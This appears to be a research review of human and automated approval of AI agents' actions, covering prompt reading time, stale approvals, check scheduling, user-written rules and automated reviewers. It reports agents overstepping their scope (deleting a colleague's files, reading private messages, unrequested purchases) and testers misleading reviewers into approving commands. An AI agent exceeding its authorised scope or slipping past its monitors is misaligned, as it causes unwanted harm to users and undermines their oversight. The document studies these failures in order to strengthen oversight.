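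*ParallelPilot* (2026) describes an interface for supervising several coding agents. In a controlled study, 16 participants completed more tasks with it, ran more agents at once and spent less effort tracking them. But some felt they knew the code less well once the tool did the tracking, and participants didn't always know how to steer an agent that needed their input.

### What careful reading costs

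In the study by Hossain and colleagues, the median decision took 16.3 seconds with a short description and 33.2 seconds with the display organised by consequence. Suppose a person supervises four agents and each asks for approval 20 times an hour. Answering the 80 prompts would take about 22 minutes of every hour with the short description and 44 minutes with the fuller display.

Forty-four minutes is 74% of the hour. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators did significantly worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time. By that standard, one person could handle seven agents with the short description but only three with the fuller display.

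These totals are probably too low. They use medians in place of averages, and a few slow decisions usually pull an average above the median. They also leave out the time an approver needs to remember what each agent was doing. If that adds 10 seconds each time, the fuller display takes up almost 58 minutes of the hour.

Waiting time grows faster than reading time. In a standard queueing model where agents send prompts at random times and the approver does nothing else, a prompt waits behind others for an average of about 5 seconds with the short description and 30 seconds with the fuller one, which takes twice as long to read. Using the fuller description for only one prompt in four would reduce total reading time to 27 minutes an hour, provided the harness can identify the prompts that warrant it.

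### How quickly a display goes out of date

Suppose something relevant to the decision changes at random, on average every 30 minutes. The chance that at least one change has happened after a wait of w minutes is:

P(out of date) = 1 − e^(−w/30)

After a 10-minute wait, there is a 28% chance that the display is out of date. The chance rises to 63% after half an hour and 98% after two hours. The 33 seconds that a careful reader needs add less than 2 percentage points, so rushing the decision does little to keep an approval based on current information. Most of the risk comes from the time before anyone notices the prompt.

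Long waits are common. Joshi (2026), in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, reports that four of the five harnesses tested on this point wait indefinitely for an answer. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) examined 20 deployed agents in detail and found that only five had to respond in real time. Seven involved human review with relaxed timing, and some deployed agents collected requests and ran them hourly or overnight.

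The formula assumes that changes arrive at a steady rate, but in real systems they often don't. In *Approved Too Late*, Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik (2026) measured staleness in five simulated systems that adjust themselves, such as a sensor network and a job scheduler. They judged each proposed action twice by the same rule, once against the system's state at the time of the proposal and once against a later state. After eight simulation steps, the verdict had changed in 5.3% to 48.4% of cases, depending on the system.

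In two of the systems, the share was close to 48% after one step and barely changed after that. In another, it rose from 16.5% after one step to 32.7% after eight. Age alone is therefore a weak guide to whether an approval still holds. A folder that several agents are editing may be like the first two systems, where the display is unreliable almost as soon as it appears.

Those figures include actions that would have been refused when checked but approved later. Among actions that were acceptable when checked, between 3.4% and 24.7% became unacceptable eight steps later. A step represents a different amount of real time in each simulator, so these percentages can't be restated in terms of minutes of delay for a human approver.

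### Early checks and late checks

A harness can also vary when it requests approval. Frequent checks interrupt the person, while a single check at the end lets an early mistake affect every later step that depends on it. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) treat this as a scheduling problem in *When Should Users Check?* and look for the schedule of checks that minimises the total time to a correct result.

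They began by watching eight people use existing agents. When a result looked wrong, people usually went back to the beginning, stepped through the agent's actions until they found the first error, told the agent how to correct it and waited while it redid the rest. The model puts a time on each part. If the last verified step is i and the next check comes after step j, the expected time to finish is:

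T(i, j) = check + P(no error) × V(j) + Σ P(first error at m) × (diagnose + correct + redo + remainder)

The sum runs over each step m between i and j. V(j) is the shortest expected time to finish from step j, and the remainder is the corresponding time after a repair. An algorithm works backwards from the last step and picks the best next check for every starting point.

To illustrate the model's trade-off, suppose a task has 12 steps of 10 seconds each, and the agent makes a mistake at step 2. With one check at the end, it has to redo 11 steps (110 seconds). With an extra check after step 6, it redoes only five (50 seconds). If the mistake comes at step 11, the extra check saves no time.

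Zhou and colleagues then had 48 people supervise a simulated agent that filled shopping carts, edited images and played a cooking game. Each person tried both schedules. The checks chosen by the model cut the average time per task by 13.54%, from 265 to 229 seconds, and 81% of participants preferred them. The reduction was about 29% when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle. When the error came late, the extra checks made the task 4.5% slower.

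Individual checks also took 38% less time, because participants had to consider only the steps since the previous check. An early check may therefore help with context as well as errors, since the person still remembers what they asked for and has less history to read.

The participants had nothing else to do while the agent worked, so they never had to regain the context of a task they had left. The average saving was 36 seconds, and someone absorbed in other work could easily lose more time than that to one extra interruption.

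The model also assumes that a person who checks a step notices whether it is wrong, and it treats everything before a confirmed step as correct. In the study of eight people, participants missed an existing error in 5 of 40 trials. Under this scheme, checking a step and missing its error is worse than not checking it, because the next search for the cause starts after that step.

The model schedules fewer checks when the agent is more accurate. In a simulated 16-step task, it schedules a check after nearly every step when each step has a 70% chance of being right, and a single check at the end when the chance is 99%. That makes sense if a mistake only wastes time, but not if a step is irreversible. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future work explore mandatory checks for high-stakes actions, whatever the estimated accuracy.

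Early checks are best for catching a misunderstood task before the agent builds on it. Irreversible actions need a check immediately before they run, when the exact action is known and the information is most current. For example, someone who approves a plan at 9:00 can't know what will be in a folder when the agent acts on it at 11:00.

### Approvals that outlive their context

Some approvals have no end date. About half of active Claude Code command-line users have written a standing rule for shell commands, and such a rule keeps applying even after the user forgets why they wrote it. A developer might allow `git reset --hard` in a folder used only for experiments, then start doing real work there a month later. The rule would still allow the command, which could now erase uncommitted work the developer needs.

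A person's authority can also pass to work that starts when nobody is there. Joshi describes harnesses in which one message from a person marks a whole chat as supervised. Hours later, an automatic message, such as a notice that a usage limit has reset, can restart the agent with that person's authority. Joshi recommends checking whether a person started each turn, and immediately refusing anything in an unattended turn that would need approval. The drawback is that overnight jobs stop more often unless their owners have written rules for them in advance.

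Sub-agents, which an agent starts to do part of its work, also extend what an approval covers. According to Surapani and colleagues, authority should shrink or stay the same each time one party delegates to another, but authority can drift because sub-agents may have their own hidden instructions, memories and credentials. A developer who approves a clean-up by one agent may not expect three sub-agents to be editing the same folder when the clean-up runs.

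If a harness tracks only "the current request", a click meant for one prompt may approve another that has just replaced it. Joshi's remedy is to give every request its own identifier and reject answers to requests that are unknown or already settled. Pressing stop should also withdraw every open request, so that a late click on an old notification does nothing.

Even a prompt approval of the right request may not cover everything the action does. In tests, Wang (2026, *Approval Laundering*) found that approved actions could have effects that the approved text didn't convey.

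### Expiry, single use and fresh checks

The simplest remedy is to let an approval or an unanswered prompt expire. But a deadline short enough to keep the facts fresh may be too short for people to respond. If relevant changes happen every 30 minutes on average, keeping the chance of staleness below 5% requires a limit of about a minute and a half. The developer who took 12 minutes to notice the prompt would miss that deadline. Joshi notes that refusing after a timeout means answering on the person's behalf, and describes an alternative in which the harness sends one reminder and keeps waiting.

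Different facts can have different limits on how old they may be. In Armesto and Kolb's example, an agent that rebooks business travel may use airline availability only if it is less than 15 minutes old. The company's travel policy changes far less often, so the agent needs the current version rather than a recent copy.

Shraga and colleagues tested an adaptive time limit, which estimates how long an approval will last from how close the system is to an unacceptable state and how fast it has been moving. With this limit, at most 1.8% of approvals expired before use, down from between 3.4% and 24.7%. In the one system where they also measured performance, the adaptive limit did not reduce performance on average, while a fixed deadline made it noticeably worse. The method needs a number to track, such as the share of lost data packets, and a folder of uncommitted work has no obvious equivalent.

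Checking the facts again just before the action is more direct. In *Runtime Control for AI Agents*, Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues (2026) describe an insurance agent that may approve claims below $5,000 without senior review. It approves a $4,800 claim, but before the payment goes out, a new estimate raises the loss to $7,200. Their system stores the facts behind each approval, cancels the permission to proceed when one of them changes, and checks again immediately before payment.

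Bhadane and colleagues replayed 42 scripted cases they had written themselves, in which later events invalidated 15 approvals. The system stopped 14 of those actions in time, but the other had already gone out and needed compensation afterwards. A comparison system caught none of the 15, but they had deliberately built it never to recheck approvals. A simple check of the amount at the moment of payment would also have caught the $7,200 claim.

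The extra safety took more of people's time. The share of actions sent to a person rose from 11.6% to 32.6%, which matters to an approver already busy for 44 minutes an hour. Much depends on which changes the system reacts to. In five cases full of irrelevant events, a version that reacted to any change made 74 new decisions and cancelled five approvals needlessly. The version that tracked only relevant facts did neither, but its designers had specified which facts were relevant.

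Making each approval single-use prevents one "yes" from authorising two actions. *HGC* (2026), a design for companies that switch between agent providers, separates approving an action from sending it. The software rechecks the approval, permanently uses up the right to send and only then sends the request. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) combines single use with a check of the current state. If a user approves an invoice payment and the company then blocks the vendor, the approval no longer works. If the payment has already gone out, the approval can't be used to send it again.

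Even when an approval can be used only once, the outcome of the action can be uncertain. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) points out that an action can fail after the software has released it, and that a timeout may leave nobody sure whether it took effect. The harness then shouldn't retry the action on the old approval. If the action was a payment, the approver has to find out whether the money moved before approving it again.

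If an approval covers only the exact arguments in a request, any change to the request requires a new approval. Hossain and colleagues' system ties the approval to the tool, file and recipient that the person reviewed. For commands that leave the sandbox, Joshi recommends that a standing permission match only a command that is the same character for character.

The table applies the four remedies to three problems from earlier examples.

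| Remedy | The developer makes new edits while a hard reset waits | A $40 payment goes out twice | report.csv gets new contents after approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry | Only if the approval runs out first | No | Only if the approval runs out first |
| Single use | No | Yes, unless the payment tool retries by itself | No |
| Fresh state check | Yes | Only if the first charge is already visible | Only if it covers the file's contents |
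| Exact arguments | No | No | Only if they include a fingerprint of the contents |

Exact arguments don't show whether the hard reset would discard new edits, because `git reset --hard` is the same command before and after the developer makes them. The harness would have to run `git status` again after the click, compare the result with the list it displayed, and ask for approval again if they differ. For report.csv, it could detect a change by comparing fingerprints, which are short codes computed from the file's contents.

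A small gap remains between the last check and the action. Bhadane and colleagues' guarantee holds only if no relevant change can happen in that gap, which is easier to ensure in a payment system than in a folder where somebody is editing files. Saving a copy of the uncommitted edits before the reset would be safer than trying to run the reset before anything else changes.

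## Can standing rules or automated reviewers stand in for an informed approver?

A harness that reruns `git status` just before a reset already does part of the approver's job. It could do the rest without prompting the developer, by applying a standing rule or passing the status to an automated reviewer.

The main argument for letting rules or automated reviewers stand in for a human approver is that people's attention is limited. People refuse fewer dangerous commands as prompts pile up, while a rule works the same way on the thousandth command as on the first. Trębacz and colleagues describe a snapshot from inside OpenAI in which 720 actions would have needed a person's approval. The automated reviewer allowed 713 and refused seven. The agent found a safer route after four of the refusals, so people had to step in only three times. Trębacz and colleagues also argue that constant prompts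 make people less safe, because frustrated users turn the checks off or write very broad rules.

Automated reviewers can improve on the approvers they replace without being perfect. Anthropic's reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the tester study, while the testers blocked 13.6%. An early version wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 tool calls by Anthropic's employees. But Anthropic says switching to automated review is "arguably a regression" for someone who checks every action carefully.

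The argument for keeping people in charge is that the right decision often depends on something only the user knows, and someone has to be accountable for the result.

### Better facts for the reviewer

Anthropic improved its reviewer mainly by giving it more context. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and told Anthropic which ones the reviewer missed. Anthropic then gave the reviewer the state of the Git folder, whether a destination was public, and rules about where different kinds of data may go. On a new set of attacks that Anthropic had not seen, the updated reviewer caught about half of those the earlier version would have missed, and missed about 2% of those the earlier version would have caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

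Anthropic doesn't report the effect of each addition separately, so the file status may have contributed a lot or very little. The attacks were also designed to find weaknesses, so 7% isn't an estimate for ordinary work.

Giving a reviewer more to read doesn't always help. When Anthropic's engineers added the agent's messages and the tool outputs, the reviewer did worse on cases where the agent had overstepped.

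Wu and colleagues tested which kind of context matters. They built 102 tasks in which a normal-looking command runs a tool that also deletes or overwrites a protected file, and paired each with a safe version that has the same command but a harmless tool. Their system, Caper, takes a snapshot of the agent's environment, runs the command and lists its effects. A model then decides whether to keep the result or restore the snapshot.

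| What the reviewing model saw | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Command only | 44.1% | 52.0% |
| Full conversation | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| Full conversation and predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| Full conversation and observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |
| Command and observed effects | 1.0% | 0% |

Seeing the conversation made the reviewer more cautious, but it still couldn't tell the dangerous tasks from their twins. Seeing observed effects let it do so. In the same test, harm occurred in 62.7% of the dangerous tasks under Claude Code's auto mode. Wu and colleagues ran that mode with other companies' models as both agent and reviewer, so the figure is better evidence about what the reviewer could see than about the product Anthropic sells.

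A trial run of `git reset --hard` would show exactly which edits disappear, but not whether the developer wants to keep them. A trial run is also less useful for an email to an auditor, because restoring a snapshot wouldn't unsend it. Caper blocks network access for this reason, so it can report an attempt to send data but can't observe what would happen next.

### Serious harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared automated and manual approval in real use. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model scored each session from 0 to 10 on how severe the harm was and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity score of 7 meant damage comparable to deleting rows from a live database.

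Among the flagged sessions, harm of severity level 7 or above that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automated review. Automated review also had a lower rate at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

This is useful evidence because the harm was real, but several kinds of selection could have produced the gap. Automated review was still optional, so users chose their own mode. Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. If users followed that advice, the manual sessions had more opportunities for serious harm.

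The percentages also depend on which sessions the safety systems flagged. Suppose each mode produced six seriously harmful sessions in the same amount of work. If the systems flagged 95 manual sessions and 250 automated ones, perhaps because a blocked action can trigger a flag even when it does no harm, the rates would be 6.3% and 2.4%. Anthropic doesn't give the real counts or explain what triggers a flag. Measuring harm per thousand sessions of each kind, flagged or not, would avoid this problem.

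Using a model to grade sessions could also favour automated review. If the automated reviewer wrongly treats "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite a shared project's history, a similar model grading the session later might make the same mistake and record the harm as something the user requested. Human graders who didn't know which approval mode each session had used could check for this.

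The 6.3% figure also doesn't measure how often people approved something harmful. About half of active command-line users had standing rules for shell commands, so some of the harmful actions in manual sessions may never have produced a prompt. The comparison is between two modes as people actually use them, and manual mode then includes a lot of automatic permission.

### When users write their own rules

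Standing rules seem to offer a compromise, since the user makes the decision and the harness applies it every time. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people who had no professional software background. Each supervised a simulated assistant for a day of email, travel and errands. The assistant attempted 18 actions, including 11 that the tasks required and 7 that went beyond them, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages.

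One group approved every action individually. For a second group, a model ran eight actions automatically and referred ten to the participant. The last group wrote rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. Actions outside these categories ran automatically.

| | Approved every action | Automated review | Own rules |
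|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreaching actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Approval rate when asked about an overreaching action | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

After adjustment, people's own rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than individual approval and 14.5 points less than automated review. Only the difference from individual approval was still statistically reliable after correcting for multiple comparisons.

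The rules blocked so few actions because most of them left the decision to the participant. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group, participants approved 133, and the other 15 ran under "allow" rules.

Broad categories explain some of this. A "never" rule for spending would have blocked the lounge pass, but also the airport ride the participant needed. That doesn't explain the choices about private information, where both actions were overreach and "never" would have blocked nothing useful, yet 23 of 35 people chose "ask". Keeping the decision open was reasonable because they couldn't know what would come up that day, but most of them then said yes when asked.

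It is unclear why people approved more after writing rules, because the groups differed in several ways. The rule-writers had an extra task at the start, saw fewer prompts and a different mix of actions than people who reviewed each action, and were never asked about actions they had already allowed or forbidden. That last difference distorts the 66.8% figure, since the people most opposed to an action may have forbidden it in advance. But it can't explain the whole result, because even when actions settled by the rules are included, 60% of overreaching actions went ahead in this group, compared with 40% under individual approval.

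Writing rules may have made people feel they had already dealt with the risk. Researchers could test this by having half the participants write rules and then showing everyone the same prompts. Yan recruited extra people for the rules group only, which weakens the randomisation, but the gap was slightly larger in the original randomised sample.

An approval in this study wasn't always a mistake. Yan defined overreach as going beyond the assigned task, and some people may have wanted the $12 travel insurance. But participants had answered questions about similar actions beforehand. In 56 cases, someone was asked to approve an action they had earlier said "never" to, and in 24 of those they approved it. The money and messages were imaginary, which may have made participants more relaxed about approving.

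The model doing the automated review in this study referred all seven overreaching actions and three necessary ones to the participants, and blocked nothing by itself. Refusing all ten would have stopped every overreaching action but left the user without a ride to the airport. Asking the participants kept the ride but let through 46% of the overreaching actions.

### Limits that nobody stated

An automated reviewer can't enforce a limit nobody told it about. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested the reviewers in three coding agents, Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. In one task, a user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets but doesn't say whose files. The agent proposes deleting a colleague's files, and the reviewer approves.

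The three reviewers allowed between 54% and 93% of the actions that exceeded the user's intended limits. Of 143 such actions, 132 broke a limit that appeared neither in the request nor in any tool output. For example, a reviewer could know that files belonged to a colleague and still have no reason to refuse, because the user hadn't said to leave colleagues' files alone.

Stronger reviewing models didn't solve this. Codex missed 82 of 84 out-of-scope actions, up from 77, and Qwen Code missed 26 of 35, up from 25. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 of 24 to one, but only because the stronger model refused to answer many of the questions and the harness treats a refusal as a block.

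Adding a sentence that stated the limits worked much better. For the same recorded actions, the three reviewers' miss rates fell from between 67% and 92% to between 8% and 26%, and all three also blocked fewer legitimate actions. In a separate comparison across several models, extra facts about the files made almost no difference until the limits were explicit, but then reduced misses from 9% to 1%. Anthropic's success with file status is therefore compatible with Yang and colleagues' disappointing results with similar facts, because information about what a command will affect helps a reviewer only if it has also been told what to protect.

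Stating the limits in a sentence helped the agents even more than the reviewers. When the agents repeated the tasks with this sentence included, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs. Spending ten seconds writing "only my own files" at the start may do more good than answering fifty approval prompts later.

Real users would benefit less. Yang and colleagues wrote the sentences from the answer key, so the sentences covered every relevant limit, and the tasks came from a benchmark whose requests are deliberately ambiguous. People forget to mention some limits and recognize others only when an agent is about to cross them. An approval prompt that shows the colleague's name beside the files gives the user a chance to notice such a limit.

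A model could instead try to predict what the user would say. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked 205 people which data an imagined assistant could share with which apps, and predicted each person's answers from their other choices and those of similar people. The predictions were right 85.1% of the time, or 66.9% when the model had no history for that person. When the model answered only the cases it was most confident about, its accuracy was 94.4%. *PrivacySIM* (2026) reaches a less hopeful conclusion from the same data, that preferences vary widely between people and that one person will share their location with one app but not another. An error rate of about one in seven is acceptable for suggesting a rule that the user then confirms, but far too high for sending somebody's invoices without asking.

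### When two models make the same mistake

Another proposal is to have a second model check the first. This helps less if the two tend to be wrong about the same things. If p₁ and p₂ are the shares of dangerous actions that two reviewers miss, and ρ is the correlation between their mistakes, then:

P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two reviewers each miss 10% of dangerous actions and their mistakes are independent, both miss 1% of those actions. If their mistakes have a correlation of 0.36, both miss 4.2%.

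That correlation comes from *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026), in which 15 models judged whether statements were true. It is the average for pairs of models from the same family, based on readings of the models' internal activity. For pairs from different families, the correlation was 0.26, which would reduce the 4.2% in the example to 3.3%. In the actual data, the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly with another method of reading the models' internal activity. Choosing a more accurate second model may therefore matter more than choosing one from a different company. Judging a statement is simpler than judging an agent's action, so the exact figures may not carry over.

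People aren't a fully independent check either. Anthropic's testers were only about a third as likely to refuse commands that the automated reviewer allowed as commands it blocked, so the commands it wrongly allowed were apparently harder for people to judge too. A human approver is most useful when they have relevant information that the model lacks.

### Silent decisions and responsibility

Automated approval also leaves the user less informed. A prompt alerts the user before an action happens, whereas the user may not notice an action that the automated reviewer allows. The reviewer's reasons can be hard to recover afterwards. Yang and colleagues couldn't determine why Codex's reviewer had made 10 of its 17 remaining mistakes in one run, because the full reasoning hadn't been saved.

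The reasoning was available for Codex's reviewer, which rates both how well the user authorised an action and how risky it is. When the limits were stated, it rated 30 out-of-scope actions as poorly authorised but only moderately risky, and allowed 16 of them. Its explanations usually mentioned that the damage would be small or reversible. This policy is defensible, but many users might dispute it, since someone who had written "only my own files" would probably expect the harness to obey.

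Users are still responsible for the results when an automated reviewer approves an agent's actions, including any lost work. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, a collection of customer stories published by Anthropic, quotes an engineer at the payroll company Gusto as saying "you're still responsible for what happens". Trębacz and colleagues say that Codex's reviewer does not guarantee security, and that testers had misled it into approving commands.

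Manual approval has the same problem when the prompt doesn't show the relevant facts. It seems fairer to hold people responsible for decisions they can understand, such as which folders an agent may touch and whether it may contact anyone outside the company. The supplier of the automated reviewer should then be responsible for how well it applies those limits.

### Which decisions to leave with people

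The people in Vorwerck's stories are satisfied customers chosen by the vendor, but they have all kept for themselves the decisions that are hard to undo or that affect other people. The Gusto engineer checks each tool call by hand when the agent is working on live infrastructure. An engineer at the robotics company Nuro uses automated review for all his coding, but reads the agent's comments on colleagues' code before they go out. At Garner Health, a manager has configured the reviewer not to approve emails or chat messages.

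Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* recommends human approval in similar circumstances, namely for high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and limits set by the user. Applied to the earlier examples, the division might look like this:

| Decision | Who makes it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent should do and must leave alone | The user, before work starts | "Keep my changes to the parser" |
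| Actions that are never acceptable | A standing rule | No forced pushes to the shared project |
| Routine actions with reversible effects | The automated reviewer | Running the tests in a staging copy |
| Irreversible actions and messages to other people | The user, just before the action | Sending report.csv to the auditor |

People are better placed to judge plans than commands, and the 39% rejection rate suggests that they take plans more seriously. Plan review is also a good time for the harness to prompt the user for missing limits, such as whose files the agent may delete. For absolute prohibitions, a rule is safer than a reviewer because arguments can't override it. Claude Code has "hard denies" for actions such as sending secrets outside the company. Its reviewer is designed never to approve these, even if the user asks, so the user has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

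Requiring human approval for irreversible actions doesn't by itself make those actions safe. In Yan's study, 29 people had rules that sent them a prompt about permanently deleting an old work timesheet. Nobody had asked the assistant to delete it, but 17 of the 29 approved the deletion. People are more likely to read each prompt if they get fewer, but they still need to see what will be lost and which limit the action might break. Caper gives its reviewing model a list of effects that is usually under a kilobyte, so a harness could show much of it to a person too.

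The division can also shift over time. Under graduated oversight, an organisation starts by requiring frequent approval and relaxes this as the agent proves reliable. OpenAI's Operator had a similar range of oversight built in. It asked for confirmation before some actions, required the user to watch while it worked on sensitive sites such as email, and declined the riskiest tasks.

Before an organisation relaxes its checks on an agent, it should check what the agent's past actions did. A thousand approvals are weak evidence of reliability if the approvers clicked yes by habit. The past actions should also be of the same kind as those that will get fewer checks, because six months of running tests without trouble doesn't show that an agent can be trusted with the payroll.

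## Which measurements capture an approver's context, and how can they be run?

An organisation that wants to relax its checks on an agent should first find out how well its approvers understand what they approve. When approvers miss dangerous requests, the prompt may lack the decisive fact, approvers may be skipping over that fact, or the fact may have changed while the prompt was waiting. A single score can't distinguish these causes, so a team needs separate measurements.

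### Measures for each gap

The table assigns measures to the four gaps. Armesto and Kolb propose the measures of human time and escalation (referring an action to a person) but do not test them. Both are executives at a company that develops related software.

| Gap | Measure | Formula or procedure | Data needed | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Display | Consequence-weighted coverage | Weight of the consequences on the screen ÷ weight of all consequences | A copy of the display, the effects, and weights agreed in advance | A complete log scores 1 even if nobody could read it in time |
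| Uptake | Effect predictions | Share of questions about the action's effects that the approver answers correctly | The answers and the effects | The questions make people check |
| Uptake | Brier score | Average of (stated probability − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 or 0 | Stated probabilities and outcomes | If harm is rare, always answering "1%" scores well |
| Display and uptake | Unsafe and legitimate approval rates | Approved ÷ all, separately for unsafe and legitimate requests | Requests with a known right answer | Either rate alone rewards blanket refusal or blanket approval |
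| Timing | Age of the display | Time of the action − time the harness collected the facts | Two timestamps | Old facts can still be true and new ones already false |
| Execution | Effect match | Weight of effects both approved and observed ÷ weight of effects in either group | The approved effects, and the state before and after | Effects outside the logged systems don't count |
| All four | Human seconds per authorised action | Seconds people spend on approvals ÷ authorised actions | Timings for every approval step | It improves when people stop reading |
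| All four | Escalation precision | Escalations where review changed the outcome or confirmed a required approval ÷ all escalations | Review outcomes and the written policy | It depends heavily on the policy |
| All four | Escalation recall | Cases that needed a person and reached one before the action ÷ all cases that needed one | An audit of actions that never produced a prompt | The person may still decide badly |

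Coverage applies the idea behind weighted omission to the approval prompt instead of the agent's report. Suppose a hard reset would discard an hour of the developer's work and some failed edits by the agent that nobody wants. A prompt that mentions only the agent's edits covers one of the two consequences, but its weighted coverage is zero because losing those edits doesn't matter. If the approver refuses an action, there are no effects to observe, so a team would have to estimate them, for instance by running the command in a copy of the folder.

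The effect match works in a similar way after the action. If an approver allows one $40 payment and the shop charges the card twice, $40 of the $80 in effects matches, so the score is 0.5. Zhu and Cai suggest using evidence that doesn't depend on the agent's own report, such as transaction receipts, file comparisons and database fields. A perfect match shows only that the display had described the effects, not that the approver wanted them.

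The age of the display is easy to record, but Shraga and colleagues' simulations showed that it is a weak guide to whether the facts still hold. A better measure is the share of actions for which a decisive fact changed between the display and the action. For a hard reset, the harness could detect such a change by running `git status` at both moments.

A Brier score of zero is perfect, and always answering "50%" scores 0.25. The score means little without the base rate. If 1% of requests cause harm, an approver who answers "1%" every time scores 0.0099 without reading anything. A team should therefore compare its approvers' scores with the score from always answering with the base rate.

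In the four-display experiment by Hossain and colleagues, volunteers rated their confidence in their own decisions. Their Brier score improved from 0.210 with the short description to 0.143 with the display organised by consequence, but they also made more correct decisions with the organised display. Always giving the group's true accuracy as the confidence rating would have scored 0.216 and 0.155 respectively. The volunteers' scores were about 3% better than this with the short description and 8% better with the organised display. Most of the improvement therefore came from better decisions, and only a little from people knowing better when they might be wrong.

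Escalation precision can vary widely on the same data, depending on which escalations count as useful. If a person had reviewed the 720 actions in OpenAI's snapshot and refused the same seven as the automated reviewer, review would have changed the outcome in 1% of cases. But Armesto and Kolb also count an escalation as useful if it confirmed a required approval. If company policy requires approval for anything outside the sandbox, all 720 count and the precision is 100%. A team should report escalations that changed the outcome separately from those that only confirmed a required approval.

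High escalation recall doesn't make a system safe either. In Yan's study, the automated review referred all seven overreaching actions to the participants, which is perfect recall, and the participants approved 46% of them.

Human seconds per authorised action is useful for planning how many agents one person can supervise, but it is a bad target by itself. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, the display with the fastest decisions had the most unsafe approvals. If the count of authorised actions includes those that standing rules allow, a team can also lower the figure by writing broader rules.

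### Better judgement or more refusals?

An approver can catch more unsafe requests by getting better at telling them from safe ones or by refusing more requests of both kinds. Signal detection theory separates these two causes. It assumes that each request gives the approver some impression of danger, that unsafe requests give a stronger impression on average, and that the approver refuses whenever the impression passes a threshold.

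Let H be the share of unsafe requests that the approver refuses (hits) and F the share of legitimate requests that the approver refuses (false alarms). Then:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the two kinds of request as the approver perceives them, and it is zero for an approver who refuses both equally often. The criterion, c, shows where the threshold is, and a positive value means a bias toward approving.

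With the short description, volunteers refused 54 of 120 unsafe requests (45.0%) and 10 of 120 legitimate ones (8.3%). The z values are −0.126 and −1.383, which gives:

d′ = −0.126 − (−1.383) = 1.26

c = −½ × (−0.126 − 1.383) = 0.75

The same steps give the values for the other displays.

| Display | Unsafe refused (H) | Legitimate refused (F) | z(H) | z(F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
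| Short description | 45.0% | 8.3% | −0.126 | −1.383 | 1.26 | 0.75 |
| With exact arguments | 56.7% | 10.0% | 0.168 | −1.282 | 1.45 | 0.56 |
| With restriction and full log | 67.5% | 12.5% | 0.454 | −1.150 | 1.60 | 0.35 |
| Same facts, organised by consequence | 75.8% | 14.2% | 0.701 | −1.073 | 1.77 | 0.19 |

Sensitivity rose with each display, and the bias toward approving fell. Between the first and last displays, volunteers refused 37 more unsafe requests and seven more legitimate ones. Under the model, better judgement explains less of this change than the raw counts suggest. If sensitivity had stayed at 1.26 while false alarms rose to 14.2%, volunteers would have refused about 69 unsafe requests, up from 54 with the first display. So roughly 15 of the 37 extra refusals could come from a greater readiness to refuse, and the other 22 from telling the requests apart better.

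The evidence is also firmer for the change in readiness (c) than for the change in d′. Between the short and the organised display, d′ rises by 0.52 (95% interval −0.02 to 1.06) and c falls by 0.57 (95% interval 0.30 to 0.84). These intervals come from a standard approximation that treats every decision as independent. The real intervals are wider, because each display's 240 decisions came from only 20 people.

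Pooling different people's decisions also distorts d′. Suppose two approvers each have a d′ of 2, but one refuses requests much more readily than the other. The first refuses 98% of unsafe requests and 50% of legitimate ones, while the second refuses 50% of unsafe requests and 2% of legitimate ones. Their pooled rates are 74% and 26%, which give a d′ of only 1.28. The figures for the four displays are therefore approximate, and probably a little low.

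Calculating d′ for each person avoids this, but each volunteer saw only six unsafe requests, and anyone who refused all six has a hit rate of 100%, for which z is infinite. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people work with AI, recommends the usual correction, which adds 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of unsafe requests, and does the same for false alarms and safe requests. Six out of six then becomes 6.5/7, or 93%. With so few requests, even a perfect volunteer can't score above 2.9, so scoring individuals requires many more decisions from each person.

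### How ready to refuse should an approver be?

A bias toward approving isn't necessarily a fault. The best threshold depends on how common unsafe requests are, what each mistake costs and how well the approver can tell the requests apart, as *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) sets out. If only mistakes have a cost, the formula is:

Best c = ln[(legitimate requests ÷ unsafe requests) × (cost of a needless refusal ÷ cost of a harmful approval)] ÷ d′

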